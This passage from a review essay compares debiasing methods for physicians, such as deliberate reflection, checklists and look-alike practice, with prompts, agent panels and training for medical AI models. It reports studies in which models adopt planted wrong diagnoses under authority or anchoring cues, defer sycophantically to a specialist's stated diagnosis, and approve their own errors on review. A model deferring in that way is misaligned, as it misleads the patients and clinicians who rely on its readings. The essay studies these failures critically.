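Deliberate reflection is a longer procedure, and the one with the most support in trials. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, set out its steps:

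1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. Return to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were correct, but are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for another.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

For the patient with the opacity, a physician who starts with pneumonia lists the cough and the opacity in its favour, and at step 4 notices that the patient has no fever (a detail invented for this example). Under infarct, the physician lists the chest pain and the same opacity, which supports both diagnoses. The physician should now see that the available findings don't separate the two and that an angiogram would. The procedure can expose this gap, but someone still has to order the scan to fill it.

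*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies of thinking-based interventions and pooled those on guided reflection. The pooled effect was 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). In one trial of medical students, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an effect of 0.38 would mean nine or ten more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The reviewers could not pool studies of any other method because of methodological problems. An earlier review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues), found guided reflection the most consistently successful approach.

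Lambe then ran a trial that found no benefit. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomised 186 students to diagnose four written cases by first impression, by reflection with two alternative diagnoses, or by reflection with six. (Students asked for six managed three on average.)

| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the student's answers | Final diagnosis correct |
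|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 72% | 41% |

Anyone who gives several answers will include the right one more often, so the middle column alone doesn't show that the method succeeded. The gap between that column and the last one is more striking. In nearly three cases out of ten, students wrote down the correct disease, listed the evidence for and against it, and then chose a different one.

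When reflection moved students between a right and a wrong diagnosis, it did so 30 times in the right direction and 40 times in the wrong one. The imbalance is small enough to be chance, so the trial doesn't show that reflection is harmful. It does show that a second thought can go either way. The net effect depends on three quantities:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × b

Here a is the share of first diagnoses that are right, c is the chance that reflection corrects a wrong one, and b is the chance that it makes a right one wrong. Calculated from the published figures, c was roughly 14% for these students and b roughly 21%, so reflection was somewhat more likely to spoil a right diagnosis than to correct a wrong one.

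The experiment most relevant to reading images had a better result. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 61 final-year students, who saw 12 photographs of skin conditions with no patient history. Students had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed the visual features for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group looked for medical words in a puzzle. Then everyone gave a final diagnosis.

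| | Reflection | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Confidence in the final diagnosis | 64.3% | 58.9% |

The headline result is a final gap of 11 points, but about half of it existed before anyone had reflected, possibly because Costa Filho and colleagues allocated whole rotation groups alternately rather than at random. The change from first to final diagnosis is a fairer measure. The reflection group gained 3.8 points and the puzzle group lost 2.1, a significant difference of about 6 points, or less than one photograph in twelve.

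Reflection did not significantly improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Both groups were overconfident, by 15 points with reflection and 20 without. On the six hardest photographs, students who had reflected were 59% confident but right only 23% of the time. This limits reflection as a remedy for premature closure, because someone who is wrongly confident after reflecting has no more reason to ask for a biopsy than before.

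Reflection may also help physicians resist a misleading suggestion from a colleague. *From Classroom to Clinic* (2025) cites a study in which 79 residents diagnosed written cases that came with a referral diagnosis. Reflection lowered their acceptance of misleading referral diagnoses from 25.9% to 17.6%. It also raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the referral was right, which a blanket rule to distrust referrals could not have done.

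A broader and more recent review found a smaller effect than Prakash and colleagues did. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 studies of tools meant for use during diagnosis. The results varied widely, but were more consistent after removing three studies that had let participants train with the tool first. The pooled effect of the remaining studies was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), or about five more correct diagnoses per hundred cases by the same conversion as before. Staal and colleagues call this small but clinically important. They found no significant differences between subgroups of studies, so their review gives no firm reason to prefer one kind of tool.

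Physicians could use reflection more widely if they learned it once and then applied it unprompted. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with general practice residents. One group studied three worked examples and then explained the procedure on video to an imaginary colleague, while a control group only diagnosed cases. One to three weeks later, both groups diagnosed four new cases while thinking aloud.

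The trained residents scored 0.59 and the others 0.51, not a significant difference. The trained residents also took no longer than the others, and contrary evidence, missing findings and alternative diagnoses made up about the same share of the ideas they mentioned (31%, against 29%). Most of those whose videos were still available had explained the steps perfectly, so they had learned the procedure but apparently didn't use it. Only 56 of 99 residents completed both sessions, and thinking aloud may have made everyone more reflective, so the training may still have a modest benefit. But the best-supported effects of reflection come from physicians and students who were following the steps while they made their diagnoses.

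### Learning what tells similar diseases apart

Kuhn and colleagues mention one study in which practice with reflection improved students' accuracy a week later. The later cases resembled the practice cases, so the students may have learned about the diseases rather than how to reflect.

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. The Rotterdam experiment had linked knowledge of discriminating features to resistance to bias, but it only measured what residents knew. Mamede and colleagues assigned that knowledge at random.

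Ninety-one second-year residents at eight Brazilian hospitals first spent two hours on written cases. Half were randomly assigned to diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and half to diseases that cause jaundice. For each case, they followed the steps of deliberate reflection and also underlined the findings that several diagnoses shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and listed the findings that would distinguish between the diagnoses. They then compared their tables with those of four expert internists and marked the discriminating features they had missed.

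A week later, the residents took part in two studies that looked unrelated. In the first, they judged whether the diagnosis given for each of five cases fitted. One of the five was a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, included to bring that disease to mind. In the second, they diagnosed new cases without instructions on how to reason. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes.

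Every resident had therefore practised on one group of diseases and not the other. The table sorts the results by whether the resident had practised on the diseases in question. (The last two columns give the average number of times, out of three, that a resident wrongly named the look-alike disease.)

| | Accuracy after a look-alike case | Accuracy without one | Look-alike errors after a look-alike case | Look-alike errors without one |
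|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Practised on the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After seeing a look-alike, residents who had practised on the relevant diseases were right 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, and made half as many look-alike errors. Both differences were significant. This is an impressive result for two hours of practice a week earlier, particularly since nobody reminded the residents of it.

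Knowledge of particular diseases made the difference. Both groups had spent the same time reflecting on the same kind of cases, so the design rules out both as explanations. If the exercise had worked by making residents more careful in general, it should have helped just as much with the diseases they hadn't practised.

It is less certain that the exercise "immunised" anyone against bias. It added 0.16 to accuracy after a look-alike case and 0.05 without one. If it worked specifically against bias, the first gain should be reliably larger than the second. To test this, the study compared residents who had practised on the diseases they were later primed with to residents who hadn't, averaging over all six cases, and the difference was not significant (0.38 against 0.33, p = 0.17). So the exercise may simply have taught residents more about diarrhoea or jaundice, which would help them on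 any such case. That would hardly matter to a patient, but anyone hoping to cure bias in general would have to repeat the lesson for every group of similar diseases.

Even the residents who had practised got most of the cases wrong. Nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond a week, and Mamede and colleagues expect that physicians would need repeated practice. The experiment concerned availability bias, which is not easy to induce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a later experiment with residents, tried to induce it in a similar way and failed. Since the cases contained all the necessary information, residents never had to decide whether to look for more, and premature closure is an error in that decision.

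### Why the trials disagree

Case difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Suppose reflection corrects 20% of a physician's wrong first diagnoses and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the first diagnosis is right 40% of the time, reflection raises accuracy by 10 points (0.60 × 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.05). If it is right 90% of the time, reflection lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, because right first diagnoses far outnumber wrong ones. Shimizu and colleagues' checklists lowered accuracy on easy cases, consistent with this pattern.

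But very hard cases may not benefit either. In the skin experiment, the reflection group's advantage was larger on the six easier photographs (77% correct against 60%) than on the six harder ones (23% against 17%). A student who has never learned what pemphigus looks like won't be able to name it after three minutes of listing features. Reflection should help most on cases that are hard enough to mislead people but involve diseases they know.

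Students who reflected on a photograph had three and a half more minutes to study it, while the control group did a word puzzle. Some of the benefit may also have come from this extra time looking at the photograph, not from the lists. A control group that spent the same time looking at the photograph again would settle this. Participants who used SLOW, by contrast, spent hardly any extra time, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when physicians stop and think.

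Many of the trials tested students, which Sherbino and colleagues and Lambe and colleagues both suggest may explain their null results. Novices already tend to reason slowly and deliberately, so a method that interrupts fast thinking would do little for them. This is plausible, but the students in the skin experiment did benefit. A lack of knowledge is an explanation that fits more of the evidence. Students in Lambe and colleagues' trial could name the right disease but couldn't identify it as the correct diagnosis, and Sherbino and colleagues' students searched for second diagnoses and reported ones that weren't present.

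Experienced physicians might do better because they know more, or worse because they find it harder to let go of a first idea. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues noted that the research was largely limited to early-career doctors, so both possibilities are mostly guesswork.

Written cases are an odd way to study premature closure because they include every finding, even those a hurried physician would never have asked about. Mamede and colleagues argue that bias would do more harm with real patients, because a wrong first diagnosis also influences what information the physician looks for. If so, trials on written cases underestimate the harm from bias. They may also overestimate how well reflection works, since reflecting on the findings one has is not the same as seeking out a missing one.

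### Evidence from practice

None of the experiments above measured whether patients received fewer wrong diagnoses. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a 2021 paper, noted that real-world data were lacking, especially from hospital wards. Staal and colleagues called for larger studies and evaluations in practice in their review.

The limited evidence from clinics is hard to interpret. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, includes a symptom checklist that didn't improve accuracy over usual care. It also reports a 77% reduction in diagnostic errors from a primary care programme that combined a standard questionnaire with continuing education between physicians and neurosurgeons. This effect is far larger than any in the experiments, but the programme taught specialist content and changed how physicians collected information, so its result isn't evidence that teaching physicians about biases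 works. The review also cites Graber and colleagues' conclusion that checklists could prevent errors in emergency departments. According to Al-Khafaji and colleagues, that study relied on interviews and users' perceptions. Users of SLOW also liked the tool, although it didn't make them more accurate.

A convincing trial would have to be large. Suppose physicians misdiagnose 12% of patients and a tool lowers this to 10%. A trial would need nearly 4,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and researchers would have to follow up every patient to establish the correct diagnosis. This difficulty helps explain why researchers prefer written cases.

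The evidence from those cases supports some confidence in deliberate reflection and content-specific help. Reflection modestly improves accuracy while people are doing it, mainly on cases that are difficult but within their ability. Checklists help when they contain the right diagnosis. Practice with discriminating features still helped a week later, though only one experiment has shown this. Seminars on bias and general reminders to slow down have much weaker support. No study has yet convincingly shown that any of these methods reduces diagnostic errors in real patients.

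## Prompts and agent designs modelled on those methods

Researchers have adapted most of these methods for AI models, usually by rewriting the prompt. Some have also built systems of several agents, which are copies of a model given different instructions and roles.

| Method for physicians | Counterpart for models |
|---|---|
| Teaching about biases | A prompt that names a bias or warns of misleading cues |
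| A checklist or forced pause | An instruction to review the answer before submitting it |
| Deliberate reflection | A prompt, or another agent, that sets out the evidence for and against each diagnosis |
| Practice with look-alike diseases | Further training on diseases that are easy to confuse |

Prompts only loosely match the methods tested in physicians. A model receives a warning about bias together with the case, so the prompt works more like a checklist than a seminar that physicians have to remember weeks later. Practice with look-alike diseases also adds knowledge, which a prompt can't do unless it contains the missing facts. General warnings had the weakest support in the physician trials, which is a reason to expect little from prompts alone.

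### Warning models about a misleading remark

The largest reported effect of a warning on image questions comes from Dietrich (2026). The study gave ten models 200 text questions and 200 questions with images in the style of the American radiology board examination, each with one correct answer among four options. The models answered every question with a neutral prompt and with three biased ones. The authority prompt added a confident, expert-sounding statement, the complexity prompt suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and the anchoring prompt introduced a conspicuous but misleading fact.

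The scores below come from *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal.

| Prompt | Accuracy, text questions | Accuracy, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |

A model that ignored the image and guessed among the four options would score 25%. The models scored below that with all three biased prompts, so the prompts must have steered them towards particular wrong answers. As a rough estimate, if a model answered the other questions as well as before, it would have to adopt the planted answer on 75% of the image questions to fall from 59.5% to 14.6%. The same calculation for the authority prompt on text questions gives an adoption rate of 25%.

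An ideal observer would also show part of this difference. A model that assigns such remarks a 70% chance of being right should follow them on the image questions, where its own accuracy is 59.5%, and reject them on the text questions, where its accuracy is 84.8%. But this reasoning doesn't justify the models' response to the complexity prompt. They lost 44 points on the image questions after being told that the sophisticated answer is preferable, which gives no information about the patient.

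It is also unclear how much of the damage is specific to images, because the image questions differed from the text questions and were harder. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on dental cases with a planted wrong diagnosis and found no significant overall difference between image and text cases, although individual models differed. When the prompt attributed the wrong diagnosis to a specialist, accuracy fell to 35.5%. The models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 41 points, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

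Dietrich tried two remedies. The first, a "bias audit", told the model to identify and disregard potentially misleading cues before answering. The second showed it one worked example of a biased prompt leading to a wrong answer and told it to avoid the same error.

| Remedy | Gain, text questions | Gain, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | 5.6 points | 15.8 points |
| One worked example | 4.0 points | 24.9 points |

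Neither remedy restored the original accuracy. If the gains are averages over the three biased prompts, accuracy on the image questions rose from about 17% to 32% with the audit and to 41% with the example. A model could reach 33% without using the image, by ruling out the planted answer and guessing among the other three, so the audit's gain doesn't require better reading of the image.

The cues in this experiment were all misleading, so a model could have earned full credit by always distrusting the user. Deliberate reflection helped residents whether the referral diagnosis was correct or misleading. Researchers would have to include correct cues to find out whether a warning helps models in both cases too.

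Text-only studies with older models found smaller and less reliable benefits. In 2024, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced BiasMedQA, a benchmark that adds biased statements to medical exam questions. The statements lowered accuracy by 10% to 26%, and mitigation prompts improved it slightly. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated patients whose biases affected what they told the model. Instructing the models to identify and adjust for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points across six models. ChatGPT-3.5, the weakest of the six, gained the most. Instructing them to separate objective from subjective information made four of the six less accurate, by up to 7 points.

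### A planted cue and the model's own hypothesis

These experiments put the misleading material in the prompt, so a model that has been warned can find the suspicious sentence and discount it.

Premature closure can occur without any such sentence. In the opacity example, the model diagnoses pneumonia from a cough and an opacity, and everything in the prompt is true, so an instruction to disregard misleading cues does not apply. To correct itself, the model has to consider an infarct and request the angiogram. A model could become very good at resisting planted remarks without getting better at either step.

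Some wrong expectations come from training rather than from the prompt. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 VLMs on images of unusual anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers, a heart on the right side of the chest, or two kidneys fused into one. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 200 images from seven kinds of imaging and pairs each unusual image with a typical one. The questions require hardly any medical knowledge, and many involve only counting.

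Mean accuracy was 74% on typical anatomy and 29% on unusual anatomy. Most wrong answers (65% to 95%, depending on the model) would have been right for a typical body. The models' answer for fused kidneys was two separate kidneys 95% of the time.

Mayer and colleagues then gave eight of the models a prompt warning that the image "might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy". Seven improved on the unusual images, by 5 to 13 points, and the other got 6 points worse. Most of the problem remained. GPT-5, for instance, had started with a 37-point gap between typical and unusual images.

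The small gain is informative, because the warning is exactly what an ideal observer would need. Extra fingers or toes occur in roughly 1 in 800 to 1 in 2,700 births. Take a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and suppose that a model registers a sixth finger on 90% of six-fingered hands and, by mistake, on 1% of ordinary ones. (These detection rates are invented.) When it registers six fingers, the probability that there really are six is:

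(0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.08

So "five" is the better answer. If the warning raises the prior probability to just 1 in 10, the same calculation gives 0.91, and the model should answer "six". A model that had detected the extra finger but rejected it as improbable should therefore have improved greatly after the warning. Most of the errors remained, so the models either didn't detect the finger or didn't adjust the odds in response to the warning.

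More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5 scored 42%, 43% and 42% on the unusual images at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mayer and colleagues raised the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 24,576 tokens, and the score went from 42% to 44%. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so on only 2.5% of the unusual images.

The 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read these images better. Counting fingers is also not diagnosis, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can abandon its leading diagnosis. But if a model reports two normal kidneys when the scan shows one fused organ, it has missed a finding that might have changed its diagnosis, and a prompt to consider alternatives can't restore that finding.

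### Asking for a second look

The simplest counterpart of a forced pause is to have the model check its own answer. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, justifies this by arguing that language models have learned counter-arguments and contradictory evidence in training but may use them only when a prompt calls for them. This argument about access to knowledge is much like the one Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues make about physicians, and it implies that a second look should help only when the model already has the relevant knowledge.

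*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tried this on text questions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old. Each model reasoned step by step and chose an answer. A new prompt then told it to act as a critical reviewer and check its own reasoning. If it found an error, it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, and the cycle repeated up to ten times.

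| Question set | GPT-4o, before and after review | GPT-4o mini, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 questions) | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams, 244) | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts, 500) | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The largest gain is about 15 questions and the largest loss is 10. The effects are small and inconsistent, as they were in the physician trials. GPT-4o answered about seven times as many MedQA questions correctly as incorrectly, so a review improves accuracy only if it is at least seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one.

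As reviewer, GPT-4o approved its own first answer on more than 85% of the questions in every set. It was wrong on 29% of PubMedQA questions, so even if every objection had concerned a wrong answer, it would still have approved about half of its errors.

*Med-REFL* (2025) makes the test harder by forcing models to continue from incorrect reasoning. It took text-only exam questions that a model had failed and appended "Wait! I need to carefully rethink my earlier thought." to the incorrect reasoning. Models with extra training on reasoning alone often did worse than before or defended the original error. This test is closer to premature closure than a planted remark is, because the mistake is the model's own, but the model still has all the evidence and doesn't have to gather more.

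Generating an alternative may also be easier than choosing it. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, had models from two leading families answer 86 competition mathematics problems eight times each. The correct answer was among the eight attempts far more often than the model could identify it. Students in Lambe, Hevey and Kelly's trial of reflection had the same difficulty, writing down the right disease and then choosing another. Mathematics is very different from radiology, but the result is a reason not to judge a debiasing prompt by the length of the differential it produces.

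### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) compared three prompts across five models, using 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* presented as text only. The baseline prompt requested a differential with probabilities. The adversarial prompt made the model argue against its leading diagnosis before giving a revised answer. The structured reflection prompt required the model to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis even-handedly, and explicitly decide whether to defend or update it.

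In one trace, the procedure worked as intended. The model's own first hypothesis, made without a planted cue, was idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), at 60%. In the next phase it noted nodules, enlarged lymph nodes and scarring that was not concentrated at the base of the lungs. These findings favoured sarcoidosis over idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and the model then ranked sarcoidosis first, at 65%.

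To see how common such reasoning was, Patel used GPT-5.4 to convert all 750 traces into graphs that link findings to the diagnoses they support, oppose or distinguish. The structured prompt increased discriminating analysis by 33%, but it had asked for this analysis, so the increase mostly confirms that the models followed instructions. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for each prompt, so it's unclear whether the extra analysis led to more correct diagnoses.

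The extra analysis did not follow a more consistent pattern either. With every prompt, graphs of similar cases were no more alike than graphs of unrelated ones. Patel had expected a model with something like an expert's mental template for kidney disease, for example, to produce similar graphs for similar kidney cases. The measure is fairly blunt, though, because it relied largely on matching labels, and even two extractions from the same trace overlapped only moderately in clinical content.

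These traces may also not be real corrections because the model received the whole protocol in one prompt and wrote everything in a single pass. The instruction to argue against its first diagnosis was already in the prompt when it named that diagnosis, so it could have given one that was easy to overturn. Human participants in a reflection trial can also know in advance what they will be asked to do, but Costa Filho and colleagues collected the first diagnosis before reflection began. Researchers could do the same with a model by sending the reflection instructions in a later message.

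### Giving the challenge to another agent

A model that tends to approve its own reasoning might do better with a separate critic. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (2025) runs a panel of agents with different physician roles, one of which challenges the leading diagnosis. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes MAI-DxO as reaching physician-level accuracy on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

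They also raise two objections. MAI-DxO's developers reported only the gains of the whole panel, so nobody can tell how much the challenger contributed. The benchmark's simulated source of information also knew the correct diagnosis and was allowed to use it to invent findings missing from the published case, so those findings could give the answer away. Having the simulator answer "I don't know" instead, as Sanghvi and colleagues' does, is not a perfect solution either, because the model may infer which tests the original physicians thought worth reporting.

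The paper's own system, MeDxAgent, has no agent whose only job is to disagree, but the paper tests the system's parts separately. The benchmark has 4,421 text-only cases. A doctor agent interviews a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, and stops sooner if its confidence in a diagnosis reaches 95%. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic doctor agent | 47.1% |
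| Improved prompt: asks age and sex first, keeps track of the questions left | 51.7% |
| Improved prompt, no early stopping | 51.6% |
| Improved prompt, questions that separate the candidate diagnoses from turn 2 | 34.7% |
| The same from turn 5 | 50.4% |
| The same from turn 10 | 52.8% |
| From turn 10, with four more agents (full MeDxAgent) | 57.4% |
| Whole case supplied at once | 66.8% |

Textbooks recommend asking questions that distinguish between the candidate diagnoses, but doing so from turn 2 lowered the agent's score by 17 points. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. After one or two answers, the candidates are little more than guesses, and questions designed to separate them may miss the actual disease.

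Preventing the agent from stopping early did not change its average accuracy. Sanghvi and colleagues conclude that its stopping rule was well calibrated, but the consultations already averaged 16 turns, so the change added only about four questions. The effect also varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by 2 to 3 points on the two sets of published case reports and falling by 1 to 3 points on the three other sets. Case reports contain more to discover, so stopping early may do more harm there.

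The four extra agents were a summariser, a panel of ten physicians (nine of them specialists), a module that looked up diseases in a medical database, and an agent that listed missing evidence. When Sanghvi and colleagues added them one at a time, only the summariser helped. The panel made the system stop too early because the ten physicians often agreed, which inflated the system's confidence. All ten were copies of one model reading the same conversation, so treating their votes as independent counted the same evidence ten times. The missing-evidence agent gathered more information, but the researchers thought it did so mostly to confirm the leading diagnosis.

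The four agents together added 4.6 points with GPT-4o. Sanghvi and colleagues think that the more varied list of candidates kept the missing-evidence agent from pursuing a single hypothesis. They also report that the design carries over to other models, but their figures for those models are less convincing. With DeepSeek V3.2, the full system averaged 54.5%, no better than the version without the four agents (54.7%, averaging its results across the five sets). On one set of case reports, the full system scored about 5 points lower than the basic agent with both DeepSeek and Grok 4.1.

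An agent that challenges a diagnosis also has to be right more often than it is wrong. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, inserted hints into text-only consultations when the doctor agent's diagnosis was shifting most. Accuracy was 50% without a hint, 60% with a correct hint that included reasons, and 48% with an incorrect one. Across the 50 cases, the doctor agent therefore made five more correct diagnoses with the correct hints than with none, and one fewer with the incorrect hints. The agent that wrote the hints knew the correct diagnosis, which a real challenger would not.

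Liu and colleagues also report that correct hints caused premature closure, because the doctor agent finished sooner and sometimes skipped the specialist. The term is doubtful here because the agent had just received good evidence, and a physician with a positive angiogram would also stop sooner.

MediQ, a 2024 text-only benchmark in which models interview a patient before choosing among several answers, found that simply prompting models to ask questions lowered their accuracy. Later work has not fully overturned this finding. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests, models were still much less accurate in interviews than with the full record, and MeDxAgent scored 9 points lower than the same model given the whole case. The newer results also show that the effect of asking questions depends on which questions the model asks and when. The same instruction made GPT-4o much worse from turn 2 and slightly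 better from turn 10.

### Debiasing or more computation

A model that reflects also writes more text, and a panel of agents runs the model many times. Either could raise accuracy without correcting any bias. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its errors vary at random from one attempt to the next. On questions with two possible answers, a majority vote of three attempts would be right 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%. A panel that gained 5 points over a single model would therefore not have shown that its challenger did anything useful. (Real attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same errors, so voting usually gains less than this.)

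In Zuo and colleagues' study, prompts did little, but a "dual-system" framework raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points. The same doubt applies to this gain, which can't be credited to debiasing alone if the framework also gave the models more steps to work in.

Some of the evidence does suggest that the content of the instructions matters. In AdversarialAnatomyBench, one sentence about rare anatomy helped most models more than a large increase in reasoning did. In MeDxAgent, a single line in the prompt telling the agent to ask for age and sex first added 2.7 points. The basic agent had often assumed that a sick child was an adult, and so missed childhood diseases. The panel of ten physicians used far more computation and, by itself, lowered accuracy.

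But these helpful instructions tell the model that rare anatomy is possible, or that age matters. That makes them more like the checklists with medical content than like a debiasing seminar or a reminder to slow down.

A proper test would compare the reflection prompt with a neutral task of the same length, such as rereading the case and restating every finding. It would also compare it with a vote among several independent answers, using the same total number of tokens. If reflection beats both, its content matters. To check whether the benefit comes from challenging the leading diagnosis, researchers could have the model argue against a randomly chosen diagnosis from its list instead.

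Researchers testing a VLM would also need to repeat the reflection without the X-ray. Suppose reflecting on the opacity case raises the share of correct diagnoses by 10 points both with and without the X-ray. The gain would be real, but it would come from better use of the history rather than from re-examining the image.

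## Training models to look, ask and stop

Removing the X-ray shows whether a model uses the image at all, but a model can use the image and still ignore the abnormality in it. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the abnormality and also trained a model on the altered images.

### Erasing the lesion

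The main test has 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT images. In 219 of them, an expert had outlined a lesion. Gurram and colleagues erased each of these lesions with an inpainting program, which fills a region to match its surroundings. They also made a control edit, a second copy in which the program filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Models answered the same question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?", about every version. They could also refer the case or request a better image.

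Evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images on which the model denied the lesion − share of control-edited images on which it did so

A referral counts as a denial. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and for one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. For a perfect reader, the gap would be 1 if every erasure were complete.

| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on unedited lesion-free images | Gap |
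|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
| MedScope-4B (Qwen3.5-4B after training) | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

All nine commercial models in the study behaved like the three in the table, reporting the finding on 41% to 62% of the erased images. When the researchers replaced the image with a uniform grey one, none of the nine reported the finding, and each asked for a better image. Something left in the erased images, not the question alone, must therefore have prompted the reports.

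Some of the erased images probably still showed the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of them without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The commercial models reported it on 65% of those 16 images, which may often have been correct. But they also reported it on 43% of the 20 images that the specialists accepted as clear. The sample is small, with one specialist per image type, but the 43% is hard to explain by leftover lesion alone. The surrounding tissue or a visible instrument may have led the models to report a lesion, though the study did not identify the cause.

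### What prompts and training changed

Gurram and colleagues tried several remedies on 150 cases with Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: a cautionary prompt, solved examples, the highest reasoning setting and the highest image resolution. In every condition, the models still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions. A worked example had helped much more in Dietrich's radiology questions, where the models had to discount a planted remark.

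Training had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on original, erased, control-edited and lesion-free images, along with degraded images for which it should request a better one. The resulting model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and still recognised about as many intact ones as the commercial models did. The researchers also trained a version with the same share of "absent" answers but no edited images. Its gap was only 0.215, so MedScope-4B had not simply learned to answer "absent" more often.

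The improvement did not carry over to ordinary images. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without from the same video, MedScope-4B had a gap of 0.243, exactly the same as before training. A comparison of four training mixtures shows what was missing:

| Training images | Gap on unedited colonoscopy pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither erased lesions nor unedited pairs | 0.214 |
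| Erased lesions only | 0.223 |
| Unedited pairs only | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.505 |

One possible explanation, which Gurram and colleagues suggest but have not tested, is that the erased images taught the model not to report a lesion from its surroundings but gave it no new examples of what a lesion looks like. They later trained a version on unedited colonoscopy frames and chest films as well. On unedited pairs from a hospital whose images were not used in training, this version scored 0.612, significantly better than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but not significantly better than Gemini 4 Argon.

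Training also taught MedScope-4B to miss pneumothorax. The model answered "absent" for all 48 chest films with the condition in one of the new test sets. Its first training stage had included only four images of pneumothorax, and the correct answer was "absent" for 80% of the training questions that named it. After the researchers added films from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without, the model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in new patients.

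### Learning from radiologists' eyes

A yes-or-no question specifies what the model should look for, but finding a second, unexpected abnormality requires a wider search. In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this search by imitation. They trained GazeX, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, on recordings of five radiologists who dictated their findings on chest X-rays while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each finding, the researchers took the points where the radiologist had looked in the 2.5 seconds before mentioning it and grouped them into clusters. The model learned to locate these clusters, follow them in the radiologist's order, and restore that order when it was shuffled.

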